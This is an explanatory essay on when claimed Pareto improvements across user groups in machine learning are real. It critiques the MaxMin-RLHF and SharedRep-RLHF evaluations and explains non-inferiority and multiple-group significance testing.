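# When reported Pareto improvements across groups are real and when they are artifacts of evaluation design

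## What a Pareto improvement across groups claims

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Machine-learning researchers apply the term to groups of people who depend on the same model, such as speakers of different languages or users with different tastes. A model usually serves some of these groups better than others, and attempts to help a badly served group often make the model worse for another. A gain for one group with no loss for the rest is therefore unusually attractive, but how far to believe a paper that reports one depends on how the researchers measured it.

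*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of this kind for reward models, which score an answer by how much a given person would like it. Users with unusual tastes supply little of the training data. On the Personal-LLM benchmark, an ordinary reward model identified which of two answers a user preferred 56.67% of the time for these users (the minority) and 87.88% of the time for users with common tastes (the majority). The new method trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one combined model to imitate the right specialist for each user. The combined model reached 75.00% for the minority and 91.06% for the majority, gains of about 18 and 3 points, apparently without making either group worse off.

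### The definition

Write U_g(m) for the average outcome of group g under model m, on a scale where higher is better. The baseline is the model or method that the new one is supposed to improve on. The new model is a Pareto improvement across groups when

U_g(new) ≥ U_g(baseline) for every group g, and U_g(new) > U_g(baseline) for at least one group.

Zhao and colleagues define it this way. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) states the same condition in terms of risk (expected error, where lower is better), so its inequalities point the other way. Some work uses only the "no harm" half of the condition. For example, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses the NH-Fair benchmark to test whether fairness methods leave any group worse off than ordinary training does.

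Because U_g is an average, a Pareto improvement across groups is a weaker claim than a Pareto improvement in the original economic sense. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2018), a paper on the statistics of experiments, uses the strict definition, under which a treatment is Pareto improving only if it helps at least one person and hurts no one. A group's average can rise while many of its members lose. The majority gained 3 points on Personal-LLM, but the new model could still predict many majority users' preferences less well than the old one did.

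### Four claims that sound similar

The invented accuracies below, in percent, are for a baseline and three candidate replacements. The larger group makes up 80% of users.

| Model | Larger group | Smaller group | Average over users | Gap | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 60 | 76.0 | 20 | 60 |
| A | 88 | 52 | 80.8 | 36 | 52 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 69.2 | 4 | 66 |
| C | 84 | 62 | 79.6 | 22 | 62 |

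Only C is a Pareto improvement over the baseline. It doesn't have the highest average, the smallest gap, or the best score for the worst-off group, so anyone who ranked the models by one of those measures would choose a model that scores lower on at least one group than the baseline does.

If the groups' shares stay fixed, a Pareto improvement must raise the average, but a higher average doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement. A has the best average in the table but leaves the smaller group 8 points worse off. Something similar happened in *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which compares ways of fitting a language model's sensitivity to toxic text to individual users. Most methods helped most racial groups, but one, PBPO, made the fit worse for users of mixed race. This finding is tentative because the groups differ in size and the sensitivities come from automatic toxicity scores. *Pluralistic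 Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an extreme hypothetical in which two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The model's prediction for the whole population is 0.5, which is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

The gap is even less informative, since a Pareto improvement can widen or narrow it. In C, both groups gain and the gap widens. In B, the gap nearly closes, mostly because the larger group loses 10 points. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it can go further than in B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a medical case in which enforcing equal treatment rates could leave both groups worse off.

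B also has the best score for the worst-off group. A Pareto improvement can never lower that score, but may leave it unchanged if only the better-off group gains. A rise in the score does not show how other groups' scores changed, or even how much the initially worst-off group gained. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. Measured accuracy on German fell by an amount within the range of noise and became the new minimum, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points.

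The Pareto frontier is the set of models from which no group can gain unless another loses. Among the four models in the table, A, B and C are on the frontier. The baseline isn't, because C is better for both groups. So a model can be on the frontier without being an improvement on the baseline. An improvement also doesn't have to be on the frontier. If a new model scored 85 and 63, C would no longer be on the frontier, but C would still be better than the baseline for both groups.

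A model can be on the Pareto frontier without being a Pareto improvement over the baseline. Han and colleagues give a real example, in which they predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Their baseline guesses the mean income for everybody, and they compute the share of the achievable reduction in error that a model delivers for each group. One standard criterion minimizes the largest regret, which is how far a group's result falls short of the best model for that group. The achievable reduction is about ten times as large for non-white workers, so this criterion mostly favors them. It delivers 82% of the achievable reduction for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, for whom guessing the mean would have been better. Maximizing the smallest share instead gives 57% to each group. Han and colleagues treat both criteria as ways of choosing a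 point on the frontier, but only the second gives a Pareto improvement over the baseline.

### A different frontier with the same name

Much of the fairness literature uses "Pareto" for a different trade-off, plotting overall accuracy against disparity (the difference between groups) instead of giving each group its own axis. *FairPOT* (2025), which proposes a method for adjusting risk scores, mentions that some authors use the term to mean that no group suffers unnecessary harm, while others mean that no available model is both fairer and more accurate. The paper itself plots accuracy against disparity.

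The two can give different results for the same pair of models. Suppose a fifth model scored 79 for the larger group in the table and 70 for the smaller one. The average would rise from 76.0 to 77.2 and the gap would fall from 20 to 9, so the model would beat the baseline on accuracy and on disparity. It would not be a Pareto improvement, because the larger group would lose a point.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out how far apart the frontiers can be. On their fairness-accuracy frontier, one algorithm beats another only if it has lower errors for both groups and a smaller difference between them. Whether this frontier matches the one over groups depends on the inputs. The two match if each group does better than the other under the algorithm that suits it best. If one group stays ahead even under the algorithm that is best for the other (say, because hospitals keep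 more accurate records for richer patients), the fairness-accuracy frontier also includes a section where both groups' errors rise as the gap shrinks. In their example, a hospital's algorithm correctly diagnoses 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients. An algorithm that was right 45% of the time for both groups could be on that section, and so be "Pareto optimal" in a sense that many papers use, even though it is less accurate for both groups than the hospital's existing algorithm.

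### Where the group scores come from

For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as toxic and harmless, U_g is usually an accuracy. Researchers run the classifier on test examples whose correct label and group they know, and compute the share of right answers in each group. Sometimes they count only one type of error, such as false alarms. Marchenko and Somov use balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, so that a model can't score well just by labeling more comments toxic.

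The usual baseline for a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training that looks for the lowest average error over all training examples and ignores groups. A group that supplies 5% of the examples gets 5% of the weight. ERM often neglects minorities as a result, but Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) point out in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* that it is Pareto efficient. It minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' errors. If another model of the same type had a lower error for one group and no higher error for the rest, its sum would be lower too, and ERM would have chosen it. Adding a penalty for unfairness can make a model inefficient. When Tanji and colleagues trained simple classifiers with such a penalty on three samples of US employment data, the results fell well short of the Pareto frontier for men and women. A Pareto improvement over ERM therefore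 can't be in the training error of the same type of model, unless the baseline's training stopped short of the optimum. It might instead come from performance on new data, a different metric or a richer model.

Language models that write free text rarely have one right answer to match, so developers train them on preferences. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers start by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. Then they collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model r to the choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

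σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model r to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the starting model. A single reward model shared by everyone tends to favor the groups that dominate the data.

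Researchers can measure a group's outcome using the reward model or the answers of a language model trained on it. Zhao and colleagues' percentages measure how often the reward model agrees with a user's choice, not how good a language model's answers would be after that training. To score answers directly, many researchers now use an LLM judge, a large language model that compares two answers in place of a person. The tested model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer. To get a win rate for a group, researchers often use a persona-conditioned judge, which is told to answer as a member of that group would.

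*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using LLM judges (they are cheap, consistent and easy to run at scale) and notes that they tend to favor whichever answer comes first. Their agreement with people also depends on the question. For *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), three annotators who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for years checked an LLM judge's comparisons. They agreed with the judge on the overall winner about as well as they agreed with each other (0.57 against 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But their agreement with the judge was only 0.32 on whether an answer sounded authentic for the person described, which is a problem if the claim is about particular groups.

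### Baseline and opponent

A win rate measures how often the tested model's answers beat those of a fixed model, which we call the opponent. The opponent may or may not be the baseline, and readers can easily confuse the two.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses its baseline as the opponent, so the judge compares a personalized training method directly with the standard method that it modifies. The break-even point is then 50%, which is what the baseline would score against itself. Mukherjee and colleagues use MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains for whichever group is worst off, as their baseline, but their opponent is a set of reference answers, so a 50% win rate has no special meaning. If a group's win rate against the reference answers fell from 70% under the baseline to 60% under the new model, the group would be worse off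 even though the new model still won most of its comparisons. The definition of a Pareto improvement therefore applies to the difference between the two models' win rates against the same opponent, measured for each group.

### What the claim rests on

Every claim of this form depends on five choices: the sample of people and prompts, the baseline, the metric, the judge (if there is one), and the division into groups. On DSP, Zhao and colleagues' other benchmark, whether the new method is a Pareto improvement depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the minority's score from 31.47% to 74.47% but lowered the majority's from 78.76% to 78.72%, so strictly it isn't one. It is one compared with another method they tested, which reweights the training data and scores 72.73% for the minority and 76.38% for the majority. The sample matters just as much here, because a different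 set of test pairs could easily turn the majority's 0.04-point loss into a gain.

The choice of judge can change the result. On one dataset, the personalized training method's win rate over the standard method ranged from 50.1%, nearly a tie, to 56.0%, depending on which of two judges compared the answers and which of three sets of instructions the judge received. The metric also matters, because a group could gain in accuracy on pairs of answers and lose in the quality of finished answers, or the reverse. The choice of groups raises what Wu and Bodhwani call the question of whose preferences define success. Zhao and colleagues divide users by how common their preferences are in the training data. Dividing the same users by age or language would test a different claim and could give a different answer.

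## The MaxMin-RLHF result for majority and minority groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) made an influential claim of this kind. The preprint's abstract reports that the method raised win rates for minority groups by over 33% "without compromising the performance of majority groups", and raised average win rates by more than 16% over ordinary RLHF. The abstract in the conference proceedings omits both figures. The method still became popular, and in 2025 Mukherjee and colleagues described it as the de facto framework for treating groups with different preferences fairly.

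### Why a single reward model fails a minority

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's choices. Suppose there are ten majority users for every minority user, and that for a certain pair of answers, majority users pick the friendlier one 90% of the time and minority users 10% of the time. The reward model that best fits the pooled choices predicts the weighted average, (10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/11, or about 83%. This is close to the majority's rate but far from the minority's, and the language model then learns to write friendly answers for everyone.

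Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into what they call an impossibility result. Write p_u for group u's probabilities of choosing each answer and η(u) for the group's share of the data. They measure how far apart two groups are by the total variation distance, TV, which for a single pair of answers is just the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking the first one (0.8 in the example). With two groups, the pooled prediction misses group u's preferences by

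TV(p_u, pooled) = (1 − η(u)) × TV(p_u, p_other).

In the example, the error is 0.73 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority. The error is larger for a group if its preferences are unusual or if it supplies little of the data. The rest of the proof shows that, because of this error, a language model trained to maximize the pooled reward must score lower on the group's own reward than the best model for that group would. The guaranteed shortfall is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker, because the model then moves further toward maximizing the pooled reward.

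For more than two groups, the main text's theorem uses a formula for each group's error that adds up its distances to all the other groups, weighted by their shares. This version of the theorem is too strong. If three equally large groups pick an answer with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the pooled prediction is 0.5, which is right for the middle group, yet the formula gives that group a positive error. The proof in the appendix supports a narrower statement about the group whose preferences lie farthest from the others, which is enough for the point about minorities with distinctive preferences.

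But the theorem compares the single-reward model with a separate model tailored to each group. It doesn't show that another shared model could help the minority at no cost to the majority, and a shared model that fits one group's preferences better will often fit the other's worse. So the evidence for the "without compromising" part of the claim has to come from the experiments.

### How the method works

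Chakraborty and colleagues replace the single reward model with one for each cluster of users. They don't assume that anyone knows which user belongs to which group. Instead they use expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between guessing the clusters and fitting the models:

1. Choose the number of clusters and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each user, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to the choices the user actually made. Assign the user to the reward model with the highest product.
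3. Refit each reward model on the choices of the users now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The language model, written π, then learns from all the reward models through a max-min objective:

maximize over π: min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is π's answer, and r_u is the reward model for cluster u. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref, and β sets its strength. The algorithm computes each cluster's average reward under the current language model, then makes one reinforcement-learning update to raise the lowest. It then recomputes the averages, and the next update is for whichever cluster is then lowest.

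Nothing in this objective protects the better-off cluster, so max-min training can produce a Pareto improvement over ordinary RLHF but doesn't guarantee one.

The objective treats the cluster with the lowest average raw score as the worst off, but people's choices between answers determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. Adding 5 to every score from one model would leave its predictions unchanged but could change which cluster has the lowest average. The cluster that the objective favors may therefore be neither the smaller one nor the one that is worse served.

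### The experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue movie reviews. In the simulated preference data, a majority of 80% favored positive reviews and a minority of 20% favored short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy test because the two preferences rarely conflict.

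The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and preferences that pull against each other. The preferences came from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, who had studied how to tailor a model to individual users. There were three pairs of groups:

- one group wants answers that an elementary school student could easily follow, and the other wants answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand;
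- one wants concise answers, and the other wants very informative ones;
- one wants friendly, funny answers, and the other wants unfriendly ones.

GPT-4 simulated all the users, choosing between answers according to a one-sentence instruction for each group. Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Users in a group all followed the same instruction, so the groups overlapped much less than real ones do. This made them easy to tell apart, and after four rounds the clustering had assigned every user to the correct group.

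GPT-4 was also the judge. It compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of Tulu2-7B before this training, so 50% is break-even. The table gives win rates in percent. Each ratio is the number of users from the first group of a pair for every user from the second, in the data for an ordinary single-reward model.

| Training | Elementary | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
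|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

Skewed data clearly harmed the minority group. In eight of the nine runs with a minority, ordinary RLHF left that group below 50%, worse off than with no training. The cause was in the reward models. On the elementary/PhD pair, the single reward model predicted the PhD group's choices 70.4% of the time with 1:1 data but 42.0% with 10:1 data, which is below chance.

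MaxMin's win rates look good for both groups, and their sum is surprisingly high. The preferences in each pair sound like opposites. If they were exact opposites, and GPT-4 judged the same answers for both groups, every win for one group would be a loss for the other and the two win rates would add up to 100. They nearly do for the single-reward models trained on 10:1 data (100.2, 99.9 and 101.0), but they add up to about 108 for the 1:1 models and to between 110.5 and 117.5 for MaxMin. So MaxMin did better than it could have by only shifting from one group's taste toward the other's. Its answers may have improved in ways that both groups value, such as accuracy, or GPT-4 may have favored something about them, such as their length, regardless of which instruction it was following. We can't tell from the win rates alone which explanation is right, or whether the result was luck.

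### Where the 33% comes from

On the elementary/PhD pair, the PhD group's win rate was 60.00% with MaxMin and 45.08% with a single reward trained on 10:1 data. The gain was 15 percentage points, or 33% in relative terms. The relative gain was 22% for the group that wants informative answers and 23% for the group that wants unfriendly ones, so the headline 33% comes from the most favorable of the three pairs.

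The "more than 16%" seems to come from the same pair, where the average of the two groups' win rates rose from 50.10% to 58.75%, a relative gain of 17%. On the other pairs, the gains were 11% and 12%. These averages count the two groups equally, but in a population with ten elementary-level readers for every PhD-level one, the average user's win rate would have risen from about 54.2% to 57.7%, a relative gain of less than 7%.

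A bigger problem is that the models being compared probably learned from different data. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the clustering on a training set of 60 users, evenly divided between the two groups. They report four single-reward models for each pair, one for each ratio, but only one MaxMin model, which suggests that MaxMin learned from evenly split users. If so, the single-reward model trained on 1:1 data is the right baseline, and the PhD group's gain shrinks to 8 points, or 15%. The corresponding gains are 2.0 points (4%) for the group that wants informative answers and 2.9 points (6%) for the group that wants unfriendly ones.

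Comparison with the fairer baseline, the 1:1 model, supports the claim in one way, since all six groups have a higher win rate with MaxMin. Taken at face value, this is a Pareto improvement on every pair. Against the models trained on skewed data, the majority's win rate is lower with MaxMin in three of nine comparisons, by at most 1.05 points (57.50 against 57.78, 54.50 against 55.55, and 57.78 against 58.06).

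There is no majority or minority when users are evenly split, though, so the 1:1 comparison can show that MaxMin handles conflicting preferences better than a single reward does, but not that it helps a small group. The comparison with 10:1 data does involve a small group, but it mixes the effect of the method with the effect of including more data from that group. Separating the two effects would require training MaxMin on the 10:1 data as well.

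MaxMin gives each cluster its own reward model, so a majority can't outvote a minority however large it is, and the clustering worked perfectly. Both facts should limit the effect of a more unequal split, but a reward model also needs enough data. If the total had stayed at 60 users, a 10:1 split would have left the minority's reward model with five or six users to learn from instead of 30.

### How much of the difference could be chance

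With 50 prompts and one verdict on each, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 10 points if the errors are independent, and somewhat less if both models tend to do well on the same prompts.

But GPT-4 probably gave more than one verdict per prompt. A win rate calculated from 50 wins and losses must be a multiple of 2%, and many of the entries aren't. Dropped ties could explain some of them. Jang and colleagues, whose 50 prompts the experiment reused, divide wins by wins plus losses. Under that rule, 57.78% could be 26 wins in 45 decided comparisons. But no fraction with a denominator below 127 rounds to 51.97%, so that entry probably pools or averages repeated comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the win rates.

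If 127 comparisons were independent, the standard error of a win rate would fall to 4.4 points, and the standard error of a difference between two win rates would fall to about 6. That assumption is optimistic, because repeating a prompt adds less information than using a new one. Even so, the PhD group's 8-point gain over the 1:1 model would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Its 15-point gain over the 10:1 model would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

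The majority results are too noisy to rule out harm. MaxMin's 1.5-point advantage over the 1:1 model for the elementary group is compatible with a true loss of 10 points, even on the optimistic calculation. The three small losses are equally weak evidence that the majority was harmed. Ruling out a loss for a group requires a different kind of test from showing a gain, and a much larger sample than this one.

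All six like-for-like differences point the same way, which is some evidence that they aren't due to chance. If each were an independent coin toss, that would happen by chance once in 64 times. But they aren't independent, because each pair of groups shares the same two trained models, and all the groups share the same prompts and judge. The evidence is therefore closer to three coin tosses than six.

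The choice of judge is another reason not to rely on differences of a few points. Jang and colleagues used both GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers to compare a method that merges separately trained models with one that trains a single model on all combinations of preferences. The merged model won 53% of decided comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 44% when the crowdworkers did, so which method came out ahead depended on the judge.

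### What happened with smaller minorities

In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues reran the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They scored the results by the groups' true preferences, which they knew because they had written the scoring formulas. The minority's score under MaxMin fell as its share of the data shrank. The two groups' scores were close only once the minority made up about 20% of the data. The original experiment did not reveal this problem because its minority was exactly 20%.

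If each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. A minority that supplies 1% of the data therefore has an error bound about ten times as wide as it would be if its reward model could learn from the whole dataset. Training then optimizes the language model for the worst-off group using a reward model that badly misrepresents that group's preferences.

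SharedRep-RLHF addresses this by adding a layer to the reward model that learns, from everybody's comparisons, which traits matter to people in general. Each group then gets its own weights on those traits. The model still needs a small group's comparisons to learn that group's weights, but it no longer has to learn what a concise answer looks like from those comparisons alone.

To test it, they changed the movie-review task so that the groups' preferences overlapped. The majority now wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive (70% of the score) and short (30%). They measured win rates against a "gold" model trained with the max-min objective on the true scoring formulas. This model scored 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority. Each cell below gives the result for MaxMin, then for SharedRep.

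| Minority share | Minority score | Majority score | Minority win rate (%) | Majority win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.445 → 0.693 | 21.38 → 25.26 | 26.67 → 21.31 |
| 5% | 0.628 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.670 | 25.21 → 26.01 | 34.25 → 15.37 |
| 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 0.592 → 0.767 | 28.31 → 31.80 | 40.14 → 31.95 |
| 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 0.523 → 0.750 | 23.97 → 31.49 | 16.52 → 26.04 |

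SharedRep is a Pareto improvement over MaxMin at every minority share when measured by average score, but only at a 20% share when measured by win rate. With a 5% minority, SharedRep raised the majority's average score by 0.10 but cut its win rate by more than half. Both measures use the same answers and scoring formula, but the win rate counts how often a model's answers beat the gold model's, not by how much. MaxMin could have produced some very short reviews that beat the gold model's and some very long ones that lowered its average score.

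Mukherjee and colleagues suggest instead that MaxMin's higher majority win rates may reflect a bias toward the majority. That explanation doesn't fit the scores well, because MaxMin's average score for the majority was lower at every share.

Another experiment used grade-school math problems, with a majority that mostly wanted brief solutions and a minority that mostly wanted step-by-step, Socratic ones. With a 5% minority, SharedRep raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288 and its win rate from 4.93% to 25.32%, but the majority's win rate fell from 30.42% to 9.5%. MaxMin did better for larger minorities, scoring 0.317 against SharedRep's 0.277 at a 15% share and 0.296 against 0.270 at 20%. At 15%, MaxMin also scored slightly higher for the majority (0.538 against 0.530), so SharedRep was worse for both groups.

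The third task was dialogue, with a majority that cared mostly about harmlessness and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, even though the majority's win rate rose from 41% to 43%. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that their method can help minorities without compromising the majority. The win rates here suggest the same, but the average scores contradict it. On the movie reviews, the average scores support the conclusion, but three of the four majority win rates contradict it.

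I would not put much weight on any single row of these results either.

On the math problems, MaxMin's score for the minority fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share of the data rose from 1% to 5%. More data about a group shouldn't lower the group's score, so scores probably vary between training runs by much more than the reported uncertainties of 0.002 to 0.004.

### What survives of the original claim

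The criticism of single reward models holds up well. The theory is sound for two groups. The reward model's accuracy for the minority fell by 28 points as the data became more skewed, and the minority's win rate was lower in all nine skewed runs than with evenly split data.

The evidence for MaxMin as a remedy is much weaker. When simulated users are split evenly between two conflicting groups, it probably serves the groups somewhat better than a single reward does, by 1 to 8 points as judged by GPT-4. The 33% figure overstates the method's contribution, because the baseline very likely had far less data about the minority. Nobody has shown that the majority lost anything in the Tulu2-7B experiment, but 50 prompts were too few to detect a moderate loss. The later movie-review results suggest that max-min training works poorly for minorities well below 20% of the data, which need the help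 most, unless the reward model can also learn from other groups.

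## Showing statistically that no group lost

Finding no significant loss in any group doesn't show that no group lost, though running an ordinary significance test on each group is the easiest way to argue for that claim. The test's null hypothesis is that the group didn't lose, and it is rejected only if a fall as large as the observed one would be rare under that hypothesis. Hemerik (2026) points out in the textbook *Multiple Testing* that researchers who fail to reject a null hypothesis make no claim, so they haven't shown it to be true.

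Suppose a group's win rate truly falls from 50% to 45%, and researchers score each model on a separate set of 50 prompts, the number used in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment. The difference between the two win rates then has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, a fall is significant only if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 16.5 points. The test would therefore miss the true 5-point fall about 87% of the time.

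The test would find no significant loss 95% of the time if the group had lost nothing, and almost as often if the loss were real, so this result is hardly evidence either way. The test would miss even a 10-point loss about three times in four. Losses are harder to detect with less data, so researchers who collect less are more likely to be able to report that no group lost significantly.

### Testing against a margin

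A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the group is fine. Researchers first fix a margin Δ, the largest loss that they would still count as no meaningful loss. The null hypothesis is that the group lost at least that much:

H₀: U_g(new) − U_g(baseline) ≤ −Δ

H₁: U_g(new) − U_g(baseline) > −Δ

Hemerik gives a version for paired data, such as two models' scores on the same n prompts. Take the difference D between the two scores on each prompt and compute

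T = (mean of D + Δ) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If T is large compared with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, any loss is probably smaller than the margin. This amounts to computing a one-sided 95% confidence bound for the change and checking that it lies above −Δ.

To show a Pareto improvement across groups, researchers have to reject the hypothesis that the gaining group didn't gain (a superiority test) and, for every other group, the hypothesis that it lost by at least a chosen margin (a non-inferiority test). A margin of zero would be too strict, because a group whose true change is exactly zero would pass only 5% of the time, however many prompts the researchers used.

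The table compares the two approaches for one group with a win rate near 50%, a 5-point margin and separate prompts for each model.

| Prompts per model | Chance of "no significant loss" when the group lost 5 points | Chance of showing non-inferiority when the group lost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87% | 13% |
| 200 | 74% | 26% |
| 500 | 53% | 47% |
| 1,240 | 20% | 80% |

With the non-inferiority test, a small sample makes the claim harder to support. The number of prompts needed per model is

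n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ²,

where p is the win rate, z_α is 1.645 for a 5% test, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power (an 80% chance of passing when the group lost nothing). With p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, n is about 1,240. It grows quickly as the margin shrinks, from about 310 for a 10-point margin to 7,700 for a 2-point one. It also depends on what really happened to the group. With a 5-point margin, about 630 prompts are enough if the group truly gained 2 points, but a group that truly lost 2 points needs about 3,400.

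Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because only prompts on which one model wins and the other loses add noise to the comparison. If this happens on 20% of prompts, the comparison needs about 500 prompts. If the two models' results were unrelated, it would happen on half of the prompts, and the comparison would again need 1,240.

The margin is the weak point, because researchers who choose it after seeing the results can always make it wide enough for the data to pass. Arboretti, Carrozzo and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for equivalence*, say that researchers should set margins before the experiment, based on knowledge of the subject. Losses within the margin can also add up. If a developer releases five updates in a row, each within a 5-point margin of the last, a group could end up almost 25 points worse off even though every update passed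 the test.

With enough data, a group can even be significantly worse off and still pass a non-inferiority test. On 20,000 prompts per model, a measured loss of 2 points has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the loss is clearly real but also clearly smaller than the 5-point margin. By the strict definition, this is not a Pareto improvement. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for this situation. Spotify releases a change only if at least one measure of success has improved and all the measures it wants to protect are non-inferior. It also tests every measure for deterioration, and a significant deterioration blocks the release even if the measure passed its non-inferiority test.

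### Several groups at once

If researchers will announce that no group lost only when every group passes its own test, each test can use the full 5% level. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. But if one group really did lose as much as the margin, the announcement would be wrong only if that group passed its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other groups to pass as well can only lower that chance.

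If researchers test five groups for a gain and call whichever one passes the beneficiary, they have five chances of a false positive. With independent groups, no real gains and each test run at the 5% level, at least one group will seem to gain 23% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the significance level by the number of candidates, so each of five groups is tested for superiority at the 1% level. Researchers who name the beneficiary in advance can use the full 5%.

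The two mistakes are worse in combination. If a change has no effect on any of five independent groups, and each group is tested with 50 prompts per model, about 18% of experiments would still find at least one significant gain and no significant loss. If the change helped no group and made one group 5 points worse off, the figure would be about 15%. Requiring all five groups to show non-inferiority, and at least one to show a gain at the corrected level, would keep the chance of a false claim to at most 5%.

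If every group must pass, real improvements often fail. When five independent tests each have 80% power, all five pass only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. With ten tests, all pass less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of missing a real improvement among the tests. For one gaining group and four others, an overall chance of 20% leaves 4% for each test, so each needs 96% power. With a 5-point margin, that requires about 2,300 prompts per model for each group instead of 1,240. The correction is larger than necessary if the groups' results tend to rise and fall together, as they may when researchers use the same prompts for every group.

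### The smallest gain over groups

The requirement that no group loses can also be written as a condition on a single number, the smallest gain over groups. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) study this number in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*. They compare a generic model, h₀, with a personalized model, h_p, that also takes personal attributes such as age and race as inputs. Following a 2022 paper by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, they define the benefit of personalization as

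γ = min over groups s of [C(h₀, s) − C(h_p, s)],

where C is the average cost for a group, such as its error rate. If γ is positive, every group gained, which is more than a Pareto improvement requires. If γ is zero, the change is a Pareto improvement as long as some group gained. If γ is negative, at least one group lost.

Cornelis and colleagues consider tests of the null hypothesis γ ≤ 0 against the alternative γ ≥ ε, where ε is the smallest gain that would justify collecting the personal data. They measure a test's error, P_e, by averaging its false-positive rate and its miss rate, so that tossing a coin scores 50%. Their theorem gives a floor on the worst-case error of any possible test:

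P_e ≥ ½ × (1 − (1/(2√d)) × √[(1/d) Σ_j R^(m_j) − 1]), where R = E_{p^ε}[p^ε(B)/p(B)]

- B is one person's benefit, meaning how much that person's cost falls under the personalized model.
- p is the distribution of B when the average benefit is zero, and p^ε is its distribution when the average is ε.
- R measures how much one person's result helps to tell these two distributions apart. It equals 1 if they are identical, and is larger the more they differ.
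- m_j is the number of people in group j. Each of them contributes another factor of R, so larger groups lower the floor.
- d is the number of groups, which is 2^k if the model uses k yes-or-no attributes.

The proof compares two situations that differ only in the average benefit of one unidentified group. Adding attributes raises the floor because it creates more groups to search and leaves fewer people in each.

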